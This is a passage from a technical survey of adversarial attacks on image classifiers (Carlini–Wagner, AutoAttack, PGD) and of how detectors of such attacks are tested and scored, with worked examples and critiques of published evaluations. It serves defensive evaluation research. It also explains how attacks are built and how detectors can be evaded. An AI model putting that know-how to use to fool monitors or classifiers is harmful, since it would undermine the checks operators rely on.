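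To keep the pixels valid, the attack also sets x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

The user sets the target, κ, the number of binary-search steps, and the number and size of the minimization steps. The attack ends when the binary search ends. Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps with 10,000 minimization steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image, whereas FGSM needs one. Other researchers use fewer. For example, *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) uses 10 search steps with 500 minimization steps each.

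The name "CW" doesn't always refer to this attack. Mądry and colleagues' "CW" minimizes the logit loss with PGD inside a fixed L∞ budget. *Learning to Verify* uses a "CW-style" attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 and 160 steps. An attack with a fixed budget may produce larger changes than the original attack, which minimizes the size of the change. A detection rate "against CW" therefore means little unless the paper gives the attack's formula and settings.

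### A fixed set of attacks: AutoAttack

PGD can fail when the user picks a bad step size or when the classifier is very confident. If p is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates this on a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the classifier's logits by a constant did not change its predictions but made PGD work much better.

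They dealt with the step size in *Auto-PGD*. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. To deal with vanishing gradients, they introduced the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR):

DLR = −(Z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

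With logits of 10, 6 and 2, where 10 belongs to the correct class, the DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged but raises the correct class's probability from 0.98 to a value that a computer stores as 1.

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks, all with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy takes 100 steps with no target class.
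- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR takes 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) also tries nine targets but looks for the smallest change, using linear approximations of the boundary much as DeepFool does. Its images lie on the boundary or very close to it.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and reads only the classifier's scores. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't stop it.

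The user of AutoAttack chooses only the norm and ε. Each component stops by its own fixed rule, and an image counts as broken if any component changes the classifier's label for it within the budget. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that other researchers had built to resist attack. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. On the CIFAR-10 classifier with the vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set of components reduced it to 40.22%.

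AutoAttack tests whether an image can be broken, but up to four attacks may break the same image, and their altered versions can differ a lot. A detector might flag one and accept another. If the tester runs each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, nearly all the examples for an undefended classifier are likely to come from the first attack, Auto-PGD, so a detection rate "against AutoAttack" would mostly measure detection of Auto-PGD.

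### Where the attacks end and what they leave out

On a linear classifier, FGSM and PGD end at the same point, so the differences in the example come from the stopping rules. The last two rows apply when the binary search has found a suitable c.

| Attack | Settings | Stops | End point | s | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 1 | After one step | (0, −0.5) | −2 | 1.41 | 1 |
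| PGD | ε = 1, α = 0.25, 10 steps | After the tenth step | (0, −0.5) | −2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| DeepFool | η = 0.02 | When the label changes | (0.388, −0.316) | −0.1 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Carlini–Wagner | κ = 0 | When the search for c ends | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | κ = 5 | When the search for c ends | (−0.2, −1.1) | −5 | 2 | 1.6 |

None of these objectives includes a term for a detector, so if one of the resulting images evades a detector, it does so by accident. FGSM and PGD use the classifier's loss, DeepFool uses its scores and their gradients, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses its logits and the distance from the original image. AutoAttack adds other search methods, but they are also designed only to cause misclassification.

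Before its evaluation stage, *Learning to Verify* uses PGD on the classifier alone and keeps only the images that reach their target class. Its 80-step evaluation attacks include a term for the detector. The budget and number of steps mean the same thing in both cases.

### Checking that the attack ran

An attack can fail because of a programming mistake or poorly chosen settings, and the failure can be hard to see in a detector's score. If many of the altered images don't fool the classifier, the detector is being tested partly on harmless images. The tester should report the attack's success rate on the undefended classifier, using only images that the classifier got right before the attack, because an image it already got wrong can count as a success without being changed.

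The attack success rate should be high on ordinary classifiers. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried. Even FGSM, with ε = 0.3, cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. If PGD does worse than FGSM with the same budget, the step size or the code is probably wrong.

The success rate should also rise with the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting one against the other, up to a budget at which the attack always succeeds. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under attack with a budget of ε = 0.7, which such a plot would have shown to be too high. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier can label correctly only by luck. For attacks without a budget, such as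 the original Carlini–Wagner attack, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate.

A tester can check whether an attack uses enough steps by adding more. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* chose 500 steps because further steps no longer reduced the change to the image. This check can miss a problem that restarts would reveal. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising PGD to 100 steps cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 random restarts as well cut it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. This classifier had been trained to resist attacks, and restarts should matter less for a classifier without such training.

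More steps and restarts don't help if the gradient is zero, so counting its zero entries is a useful check. Another quick test is to try random changes within the same budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* notes that if random search finds adversarial examples that a standard attack missed, the attack needs improving.

The tester should also measure each finished image against the budget. Mistakes are easy when the classifier rescales its inputs, because an ε of 0.1 on the rescaled values may correspond to a different change in the original pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments used rescaled images. Pixels can also go outside the valid range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping FGSM's output to that range as an option the user can configure.

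An ordinary image file stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the attacks work with fractions. Rounding can undo an attack that has only just succeeded. Suppose the two inputs in the example must be multiples of 0.25. DeepFool's point (0.388, −0.316) rounds to (0.5, −0.25), where s = 0.5 and the answer is A again. The κ = 5 point (−0.2, −1.1) rounds to (−0.25, −1), where s = −4.75 and the answer is still B.

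Carlini and Wagner found that rounding pixel values rarely affects FGSM with ε = 0.1 but can weaken their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. They count successes only after rounding, and when rounding weakens an attack, they can repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time. A tester can catch most of these errors by saving the altered images as ordinary lossless image files and computing the distances, labels and detector scores from the reloaded images.

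## How a detector is tested and scored

A tester fits the detector, sets its threshold on clean images, attacks images not used in either step, decides which results to count, and computes a score. Each step involves choices, so two testers can report quite different scores for the same detector and attack.

### Fitting the detector

*Supervised* detectors learn from examples of attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for example, learned from 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a copy of each altered by one attack. *Unsupervised* detectors learn only what clean images look like and flag anything that doesn't fit. A supervised detector can pick up on fine details of the attack in its training data, but it may miss other attacks. An unsupervised detector doesn't require its designer to guess the attack, but it may also flag unusual clean images.

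A detector that looks unsupervised can still need labelled attack examples. OpenMax models a network's normal activity on clean images, but it has two settings that a user must choose using labelled attack examples. Miller and colleagues used 137 examples for FGSM and 152 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and they therefore count OpenMax as supervised. The design of a detector can also depend on the attack. Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to a middle layer of the classifier for most attacks but to a later layer for DeepFool, where it worked better. An operator has to pick one layer before knowing which attack will come.

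A supervised detector can also learn a false rule, such as that any noisy image is adversarial. To guard against this, two of the detectors that Aldahdooh and colleagues compared are also trained on noisy copies of clean images. These copies are labeled "clean", and their noise is about as large as the attack's changes.

The tester needs separate images for each step. *Learning to Verify* trains a second network, the verifier, to judge whether an image supports the class that the base classifier chose. *Learning to Verify* divides the labelled training images into four parts:

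- 20% for finding patterns of network activity that help to generate difficult training attacks
- 50% for training the verifier
- 15% for choosing which version of the verifier to keep
- 15% for setting the thresholds

The base classifier trains on the first two parts, and nobody uses the official test set until the final evaluation. The images used to set the detector's threshold must stay out of the classifier's training set because, as Miller and colleagues note, classifiers tend to be more confident on images they trained on. If a detector relies on the classifier's confidence, a threshold set on training images will produce too many false alarms on new ones.

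### Setting the threshold

To aim for a 5% FPR, the tester scores a set of clean calibration images and puts the threshold just below the highest 5% of scores. With 1,000 images, 50 score above it. This step needs no attack images, even for a supervised detector.

*Learning to Verify* sets a separate threshold for each class that the base classifier can predict. With a single threshold, the classes whose clean images are hardest to recognize would produce most of the false alarms. But separate thresholds need more data. The calibration part contains 7,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or about 750 per class. At a target of 5%, about 38 of those lie above each threshold. At 1%, only seven or eight would, and a couple of odd images could move the threshold noticeably. If a class has fewer than 20 calibration images, the method uses a threshold computed from the calibration images of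 all classes. On test images, the average FPR was between 5.13% and 5.55% on each of three datasets.

A detector's actual FPR can differ from its target by much more. Aldahdooh and colleagues set MagNet's detector to a 5% FPR using clean images from the training set, but its FPR on CIFAR-10 test images was only 0.77%. They set another detector, SFAD, to 10% and measured 16.38% on a dataset with 200 classes. Such differences distort comparisons, because lowering a detector's threshold can raise its detection rate but never reduce it. MagNet's detection rate on CIFAR-10 would have been at least as high, and perhaps much higher, if its threshold had been lowered until its FPR matched that of the other detectors.

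Using test images to set the threshold hides this problem. Aldahdooh and colleagues calculated the threshold for a detector called DNR from clean test images, aiming for an FPR of 10%, and got 10.01% on CIFAR-10. This method nearly guarantees a match, so the result is not evidence that the threshold will work on new images. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns a different kind of detector, recommends setting thresholds without test data and then reporting how they perform on each test set.

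### Which images count

Testers usually attack only images that the classifier labels correctly. Otherwise, accepting an unchanged image that the classifier had already mislabeled could lower the detector's score.

Clean images that the classifier gets wrong should stay in the clean set, because an operator can't know in advance which images those will be and so can't drop them. Miller and colleagues report that these images are harder to tell from attacks than the ones the classifier gets right, so leaving them out will probably make the FPR look too low. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and the detector flags 3% of those and 30% of the other 1,000. It raises 570 false alarms, an FPR of 5.7%, but a tester who dropped the misclassified images would report 3%.

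Flagging a clean image counts as a false positive even if the classifier misclassified it, though the flag may be useful because it stops a wrong answer. It therefore helps to report the false positive rate separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

Testers must also decide whether to count failed attacks, in which the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. In some of Metzen and colleagues' tests, ε was the smallest value they tried that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Nearly 30% of the altered images could therefore still have had the right label, and flagging them counted as a success for the detector. Counting failed attacks can make a detector that responds to any change in the pixels look better at stopping harm than it is, because it will flag them. It can also make a detector look worse if it responds to signs of the wrong class, since it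 may then accept these images.

Scoring a detector only on successful attacks keeps failed ones from distorting the detection rate, but the tester must then also report how many attacks failed. An attack that succeeds on 5% of images probably succeeds on the easiest ones, and the detection rate for those may not apply to the rest. Metzen and colleagues dropped failed attacks when they tested a detector-aware attacker. Such an attacker can focus so heavily on passing the detector that it leaves the image unchanged and doesn't fool the classifier.

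Testers often put each altered image and its original in the same test set so that the altered and clean images show the same subjects. If most of the altered images showed cats and most of the clean ones showed ships, a detector could score well by recognizing cats. But pairing can inflate the score if one image in a pair is used for training and the other for testing. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained some detectors on 70% of the test data and evaluated them on the remaining 30%. With a split like this, testers have to keep each original and its altered version in the same portion.

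A tester should also compare every altered image with every clean image, as the AUROC does, rather than only with its own original. This is fairer because a deployed detector never sees the original. Suppose three clean images score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and their altered copies score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Every copy scores higher than its original, so the detector would get a perfect result if each copy were compared only with its original. But the copy scores higher in only six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67.

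### Training and testing on the same attack

If the tester trains and tests a detector on the same attack, the score measures only how well the detector recognizes new examples of that attack, not how well it will handle an unfamiliar one.

For two supervised detectors, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a new copy for each attack and tested it on that attack alone. Their CIFAR-10 table lists 18 attack settings, so each detector's average combines results from 18 differently trained copies and doesn't describe any single detector an operator could deploy. The false positive rate of one of the two, LID, ranged from 0% to 24.71% depending on the attack in its training set.

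*NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial examples from graphs of how a network processed each input, reports three kinds of test separately:

- The detector trains on one attack, with 800 clean and 800 adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, and faces 200 new examples of each.
- One detector trains on a mixture of attacks and then faces each of them in turn. The paper avoids calling this "attack-agnostic", because the detector has seen every attack during training.
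- The detector trains only on attacks that use the classifier's parameters and faces attacks that don't, and then the other way round.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, also has a separate "cross-attack" test. The test uses one attack to choose the internal features the detector reads and a different attack to evaluate the detector.

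An attack described as "unseen" can still be very similar to the training attack. *Learning to Verify* trains on PGD and counts Auto-PGD as unseen, although Auto-PGD is a refinement of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUROC was 0.791 against both. The paper's L2 attack is a harder test of generalization, since the verifier was trained only on L∞ attacks.

### Three protocols compared

The tests by Metzen and colleagues, by Miller and colleagues, and in *Learning to Verify* differ at almost every step. The first row describes Metzen and colleagues' test against an attacker without access to the detector.

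| Protocol | Clean test images | Images attacked | Failed attacks | Threshold | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | Whole test set | Whole test set | Kept | The detector's own yes-or-no decision | Accuracy |
| Miller and colleagues | Whole test set | Correctly classified test images | Dropped | Varied to draw a ROC curve | AUROC |
| *Learning to Verify* | 2,000, balanced by class | Correctly classified test images | Dropped; 1,000 successes kept | Set on separate clean images | AUROC, TPR at 1% and 5% FPR, share of attacks accepted |

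Metzen and colleagues' score, which they call *detectability*, is the share of correct decisions on a test set that is half clean and half altered. This works out as the average of the TPR and the share of clean images that the detector accepts:

accuracy = ½ · (TPR + 1 − FPR)

An accuracy of 60% could therefore come from a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or from one that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner make the same objection to accuracy, also using 60%, and ask researchers to report the TPR and FPR separately. Metzen and colleagues' score is reasonable for their original question, whether a network can learn to recognize such small changes at all, but it is much less informative about whether anyone could use the detector.

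Miller and colleagues' test set is closer to what a deployed detector would face, because the clean part includes images that the classifier gets wrong. However, their attack counts don't match their description. Their classifier is 89.47% accurate on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it labels about 8,947 correctly. They say they attacked only those, with one attack per image, but report 9,243 successful FGSM images and 9,920 successful Carlini–Wagner images. At least some of these must have come from other images, which makes it hard to tell how much the filter affected the results.

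The protocol in *Learning to Verify* has the clearest separation between setting the threshold and measuring performance. It also balances the attacks, with 100 successful examples for each of the ten target classes, and repeats the experiment with three random seeds. The repeats matter because on CIFAR-10 the TPR at a 5% FPR had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across runs. The paper's attacks take the detector into account, but the same protocol would work for attacks that ignore it.

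### The joint evasion rate

When the tester has kept only successful attacks, the detection rate leaves out how often the attack fools the classifier in the first place. The joint evasion rate puts that back:

joint evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − TPR on successful attacks)

The joint evasion rate, which Miller and colleagues call the *effective attack success rate*, is the share of altered images that both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 correctly classified images and 600 of them fool the classifier. If the detector flags 480 of those 600, its true positive rate (TPR) is 80%, and the joint evasion rate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, or 120 of the 1,000 images.

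The formula works only if the TPR excludes failed attacks. If the detector also flags 100 of the 400 failures, it has flagged 580 of the 1,000 altered images, or 58%. A tester who used 58% as the TPR would get 0.6 × 0.42, or about 25%, more than twice the true figure.

Two attacks with similar detection rates can have very different joint evasion rates. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested *feature squeezing*, which compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, such as a smoothed one. On CIFAR-10, it detected 68% of successful examples from a high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack and 71% from a version of PGD that limits the total change across all pixels. However, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.11% to 46.51%, while PGD reduced it to 10.56%. These figures imply that the attacks succeeded on roughly 48% and 88% of the images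 that the classifier originally got right. Multiplying these success rates by the share of successful examples that went undetected gives joint evasion rates of about 15% and 26%.

In *Learning to Verify*, attack success ranged from 96.4% to nearly 100%, so including failed attacks lowers the evasion rate only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 57.2% of successful PGD examples, so the joint evasion rate, the share of all attempts that both succeed against the classifier and pass the detector, is between 55% and 57%. These attacks count as successful only if they reach a chosen target class, so an attacker who would accept any wrong class might succeed more often.

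### Why the AUROC can mislead

The AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. Most of that range is irrelevant in practice, because nobody would run a detector that flags half of all clean inputs. FPRs up to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a detector can catch no adversarial examples at those FPRs and still score 0.99.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of attacks at a low FPR. Suppose detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A scores 5% of clean images above every attack and the other 95% below every attack, so it catches no attacks until its FPR reaches 5%, and then it catches them all. Detector B scores 90% of attacks above every clean image and the other 10% no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5. At an FPR of 1%, A catches no attacks and B catches about 90%.

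Some real detectors perform similarly to detector A. *Learning to Verify* reports an AUROC of 0.715 against its L2 attack on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The detector caught 1.6% of the attacks at a 1% FPR and only 2.4% at a 5% FPR, where flagging inputs at random would catch about 5%.

Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting at least the TPR at a 1% FPR, and preferably the whole ROC curve. A shared FPR makes detectors comparable, and 1% is closer to what an operator might tolerate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the AUROC as their main measure and add accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Two detectors can have very different FPRs at that threshold, so their accuracies don't compare them at the same rate of false alarms.

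The 1% figure depends on few images. A detector that flags 20 of 2,000 clean images could plausibly have a true FPR between about 0.6% and 1.5%. Testers also usually read the figure off the ROC curve for the test images, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. For PGD on CIFAR-10, *Learning to Verify* gives a TPR of 38.8% at a 5% FPR. With the thresholds set on calibration images, as an operator would set them, the TPR was 42.8% at an FPR of 5.55%.

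### When attacks are rare

Many test sets contain equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but a deployed detector may receive thousands of clean inputs for every attack. This imbalance doesn't change the TPR or FPR, but it greatly lowers the *precision*, the share of alarms that are real.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. On average, it catches 9.5 of the attacks and flags 499.5 of the 9,990 clean inputs. Only 9.5 of the roughly 509 alarms are real, so its precision is 1.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the same detector's precision would be 95%.

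In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table shows the precision of a detector with a TPR of 95%.

| Share of inputs that are adversarial | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

Even at a 1% FPR, more than nine in ten alarms are false when one input in a thousand is adversarial. The table also makes detectors look better than they usually are, because it keeps the TPR at 95% in every column. Raising a real detector's threshold usually lowers its TPR as well as its FPR.

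Precision therefore means little unless the tester states how common attacks are. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* chooses its threshold well, setting it on clean images for a 2% FPR. It then reports precision, *recall* (another name for the TPR) and the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The precision and F1 score apply only where half of all inputs are attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* recommends reporting precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% and 10%, and warns that a detector that ranks inputs well can still raise mostly false alarms.

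A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a reviewer who checks the 509 flagged inputs, about 5% of the total, will see 95% of the attacks. This checking may be worthwhile for large payments but not for holiday photographs. The share of inputs that are attacks is hard to know in advance and can change suddenly, because an attacker may send none for months and then hundreds in a day.

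### Correct answers lost to false alarms

If the system withholds its answer whenever the detector raises an alarm, false alarms also reduce the system's accuracy on clean inputs, because a user gets a correct answer only if the classifier is right and the detector accepts the input.

Flagging a clean image loses a correct answer only if the classifier labelled that image correctly. On the 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images in *Learning to Verify*, the base classifier was right 93.4% of the time on average, and the detector flagged 5.55%. Users would therefore get correct answers to between 87.9% of inputs, if the classifier had labelled every flagged image correctly, and 93.4%, if it had mislabelled them all. The tester can find the exact figure by counting the images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts.

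Miller and colleagues report a related measure, the classifier's accuracy on the clean images that the detector accepts. In the CIFAR-10 example, it would be between 93.0% and 98.9%, which could be higher than the classifier's accuracy without a detector. The measure can also favor overly cautious systems, because one that rejects nine inputs in ten and classifies the easiest one correctly scores 100%. It is informative only when reported with the FPR.

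## What detectors measure and how many of these attacks they catch

An attack on the classifier alone is designed to cause a wrong label with a small change to the image. The classifier computes thousands of intermediate values before it produces a label, and the attack's objective does not constrain them. If the attack produces intermediate values that are rare for clean images, a detector can use them to identify it.

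### Why a wrong label leaves traces

ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, reduces each image to 512 numbers, its *features*, which a last layer turns into logits:

Z = Wh + b

Here h is the list of features, and W and b are parameters. With ten classes, W has ten rows, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. The attack's loss depends on the logits, so moving the features in those directions doesn't change the loss either. But the attacker can only change pixels, and a pixel change that raises the wrong class's logit usually shifts the features in many other directions too, with nothing in the loss to reverse those shifts.

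The limit on the size of the change doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the pixels. Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change deeper in the network, just as they can add up to a large change in a logit.

Eniser and colleagues argue that a prediction can change only if the activity of the output neurons changes, which requires different activity in earlier layers. This is correct, but different activity alone doesn't reveal an attack, because clean photographs of a cat and a dog also produce different activity. A detector needs a pattern that is unusual for clean images of every class. The attack's objective doesn't require or prevent such a pattern, so only experiments can show how often one appears.

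Metzen and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect regularity in the changes attacks make, which they take from earlier work by Tanay and Griffin. Clean images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. If the classifier's decision boundary runs close to that part and nearly parallel to it, the shortest path across the boundary leaves that part in much the same direction from many starting points, and a detector can learn that direction. If the changes instead varied haphazardly among many possibilities, a small detector would have little to learn. Metzen and colleagues conclude from their results that the attacks they tested were regular enough for a detector to learn.

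### Learning the trace from hidden activity

Metzen and colleagues trained a small network to find the trace without specifying what it should look for. This detector branches off from the classifier and outputs p, the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. Training minimizes −log(1 − p) on clean images and −log p on adversarial ones. They usually attached the detector to a middle layer of the classifier, which already represents fairly abstract features but still keeps the full spatial resolution of the image.

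On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled 91.3% of unaltered test images. The L∞ attacks changed each colour value by at most 1 to 4 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The detector was tested on sets of images that were half clean and half altered. For every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, it correctly identified more than 80% of the images as clean or altered. For attacks that pushed accuracy below 10%, it identified more than 90% correctly. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect, and DeepFool was among the hardest.

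These results were impressive in 2017, but accuracy alone doesn't determine the false positive rate. With 80% accuracy, the detector might have caught 65% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean images, or 80% of attacks while flagging 20%.

Metzen and colleagues also tried larger photographs, using ten ImageNet classes and the VGG16 classifier. Detection accuracy was 85% or more for every attack except one, an iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400 on a scale from 0 to 255. For the 224 × 224 colour images that VGG16 takes, this is roughly one brightness step per colour value. A detector trained on this attack did no better than guessing, but one trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognized the weaker version with 78% accuracy. The weaker attack therefore left a detectable trace that the first detector had not learned to recognize, so a low score can reflect a badly trained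 detector rather than an attack that leaves nothing to detect.

RAID, Eniser and colleagues' detector, uses much less of the network. It records the activity of every neuron on clean images and on altered copies, then drops the half of the neurons whose average activity differs least between the two. It then picks 64 of the remaining neurons at random and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on their activity.

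Eniser and colleagues trained and tested RAID on each of six attacks in turn, and then on all six together. The results below are averages over eight runs.

| Attack | MNIST: TPR | MNIST: FPR | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-10: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| FGSM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 1% | 87% | 20% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93% | 5% | 93% | 24% |
| All six attacks | 99% | 16% | 99% | 34% |

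The perfect scores come from attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is almost ten times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and the changes are easy to see. In tests against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which make much smaller changes, RAID wrongly flagged at least a fifth of clean CIFAR-10 images. The rate would probably be higher in practice, because Eniser and colleagues removed the clean images that the classifier got wrong, about 18% of the total.

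Training on all six attacks made false alarms even more common. The training and test halves of the data each held roughly seven altered CIFAR-10 images for every clean one, which biases a random forest toward labeling doubtful images adversarial. A higher threshold would lower the FPR but also catch fewer attacks. The AUROC for the six attacks together was 0.96, so the forest ranked images better than its yes-or-no decisions suggest.

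### Density and distance in feature space

Another group of detectors compares an input's features with those of known clean images. Call the input's features z, the features of n clean reference images z₁ to zₙ, and the distance from z to its j-th nearest reference image rⱼ. The simplest score is the average distance to the k nearest reference images, usually called the *k-NN distance*:

(r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

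*Kernel density* measures how crowded the neighbourhood is. It gives each reference image a weight that falls off with distance, and averages the weights:

(1/n) · Σ exp(−‖z − zⱼ‖² / 2b²)

The bandwidth b sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With b = 1, a reference image at distance 1 contributes 0.61, and one at distance 3 contributes 0.01. A low density suggests an attack.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes into account that clean features vary more in some directions than in others:

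√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the clean features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. An input 2 units from the mean along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while an input equally far from the mean along the second axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.

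*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance:

LID = −k / Σ log(rⱼ / rₖ), summed over the k nearest neighbours

If the data around a point fill an m-dimensional space evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like rᵐ, and the formula gives approximately m. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1 because their distances are more similar. Doubling every distance doubles the k-NN distance but leaves LID unchanged, so the two scores can disagree. An input far from the clean images has a large k-NN distance, and its neighbours tend to be at similar distances, which raises its LID too.

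Detectors can also use class labels. Distance-based Surprise Adequacy, which Eniser and colleagues compared with RAID, measures the distance from an input to the nearest clean image in the class the network assigned, and the distance from that image to the nearest image of another class. The input is suspicious if the first distance is large relative to the second. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 depending on the attack.

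*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied all four basic scores to vision-language models. One of these models, CLIP, turns images and captions into lists of numbers, or *embeddings*, in a shared space. It classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Another, ALBEF, adds a stage that fuses the image and text embeddings into one.

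Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked the images with ten iterative steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255, without trying to evade any detector. The attack pushes either the image embedding or ALBEF's fused embedding away from its original position, rather than targeting a label. The table gives their results on ImageNet. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. The CLIP model is the ResNet-50 version.

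| Score | CLIP, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, fused embedding attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 0.997; 1.6% | 0.986; 7.2% | 0.519; 93.6% |
| LID | 0.993; 1.9% | 0.919; 29.4% | 0.788; 67.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.966; 9.3% | 0.999; 0.2% | 0.814; 64.8% |
| Kernel density | 0.987; 7.2% | 0.968; 16.9% | 0.668; 81.8% |

Detection is excellent in the first two columns, but the attack makes it easy by moving the image embedding as far as it can, since the detector measures how far that embedding is from the others. The last column, where the attack targets the fused embedding, is a better test of the idea that attacks leave traces in quantities they don't target. Three of the four scores use only the image embedding, while LID also uses the fused one. On ImageNet, the k-NN distance is almost useless against this attack. The Mahalanobis distance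 does somewhat better, but catching 95% of attacks with it means flagging nearly two-thirds of clean images. These results show that the traces can be faint, although on CIFAR-10 all four scores still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 against the same attack.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that clean embeddings lie near a *manifold*, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. They prove that an embedding more than three times as far from the manifold as any clean embedding has a larger expected distance to a random clean embedding than a clean one does. They found supporting evidence in CLIP, where adversarial embeddings spread more into directions in which clean ones hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions the most weight.

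The proof doesn't guarantee that every attack moves the embedding that far, and one attack on TCL, a model similar to ALBEF, did not. The attack targeted TCL's fused embedding in a test of matching Flickr30k photographs to captions. The k-NN distance had an AUROC of 0.33, which means the attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbours than the clean images were.

The LID results also need some caution. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues combine the LID values of several layers with a small classifier, which they train on 80% of a shuffled set of clean and altered images and test on the rest. The training part therefore includes examples of the attack used in the test, and may also include the originals of altered test images. The other three scores don't have this problem, because the 80% serves only to set their thresholds, which don't affect the AUROC.

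### Instability under small disturbances

Detectors can also disturb the input or the network and check whether the predicted label changes. An image that has only just crossed a decision boundary, such as one from DeepFool, may easily cross back. A typical clean image lies further from the boundary and should keep its label.

One source of disturbance is *dropout*, a technique that switches off a random selection of neurons. Engineers normally use it during training, but a detector can leave it on and run the same image through the network T times. If pₜ is the list of class probabilities on run t and p̄ is the average list, the detector can measure their spread as

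(1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − p̄‖²

A high spread in the probabilities across runs suggests an attack. The spread is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if two classes each get a probability of 1 in half the runs.

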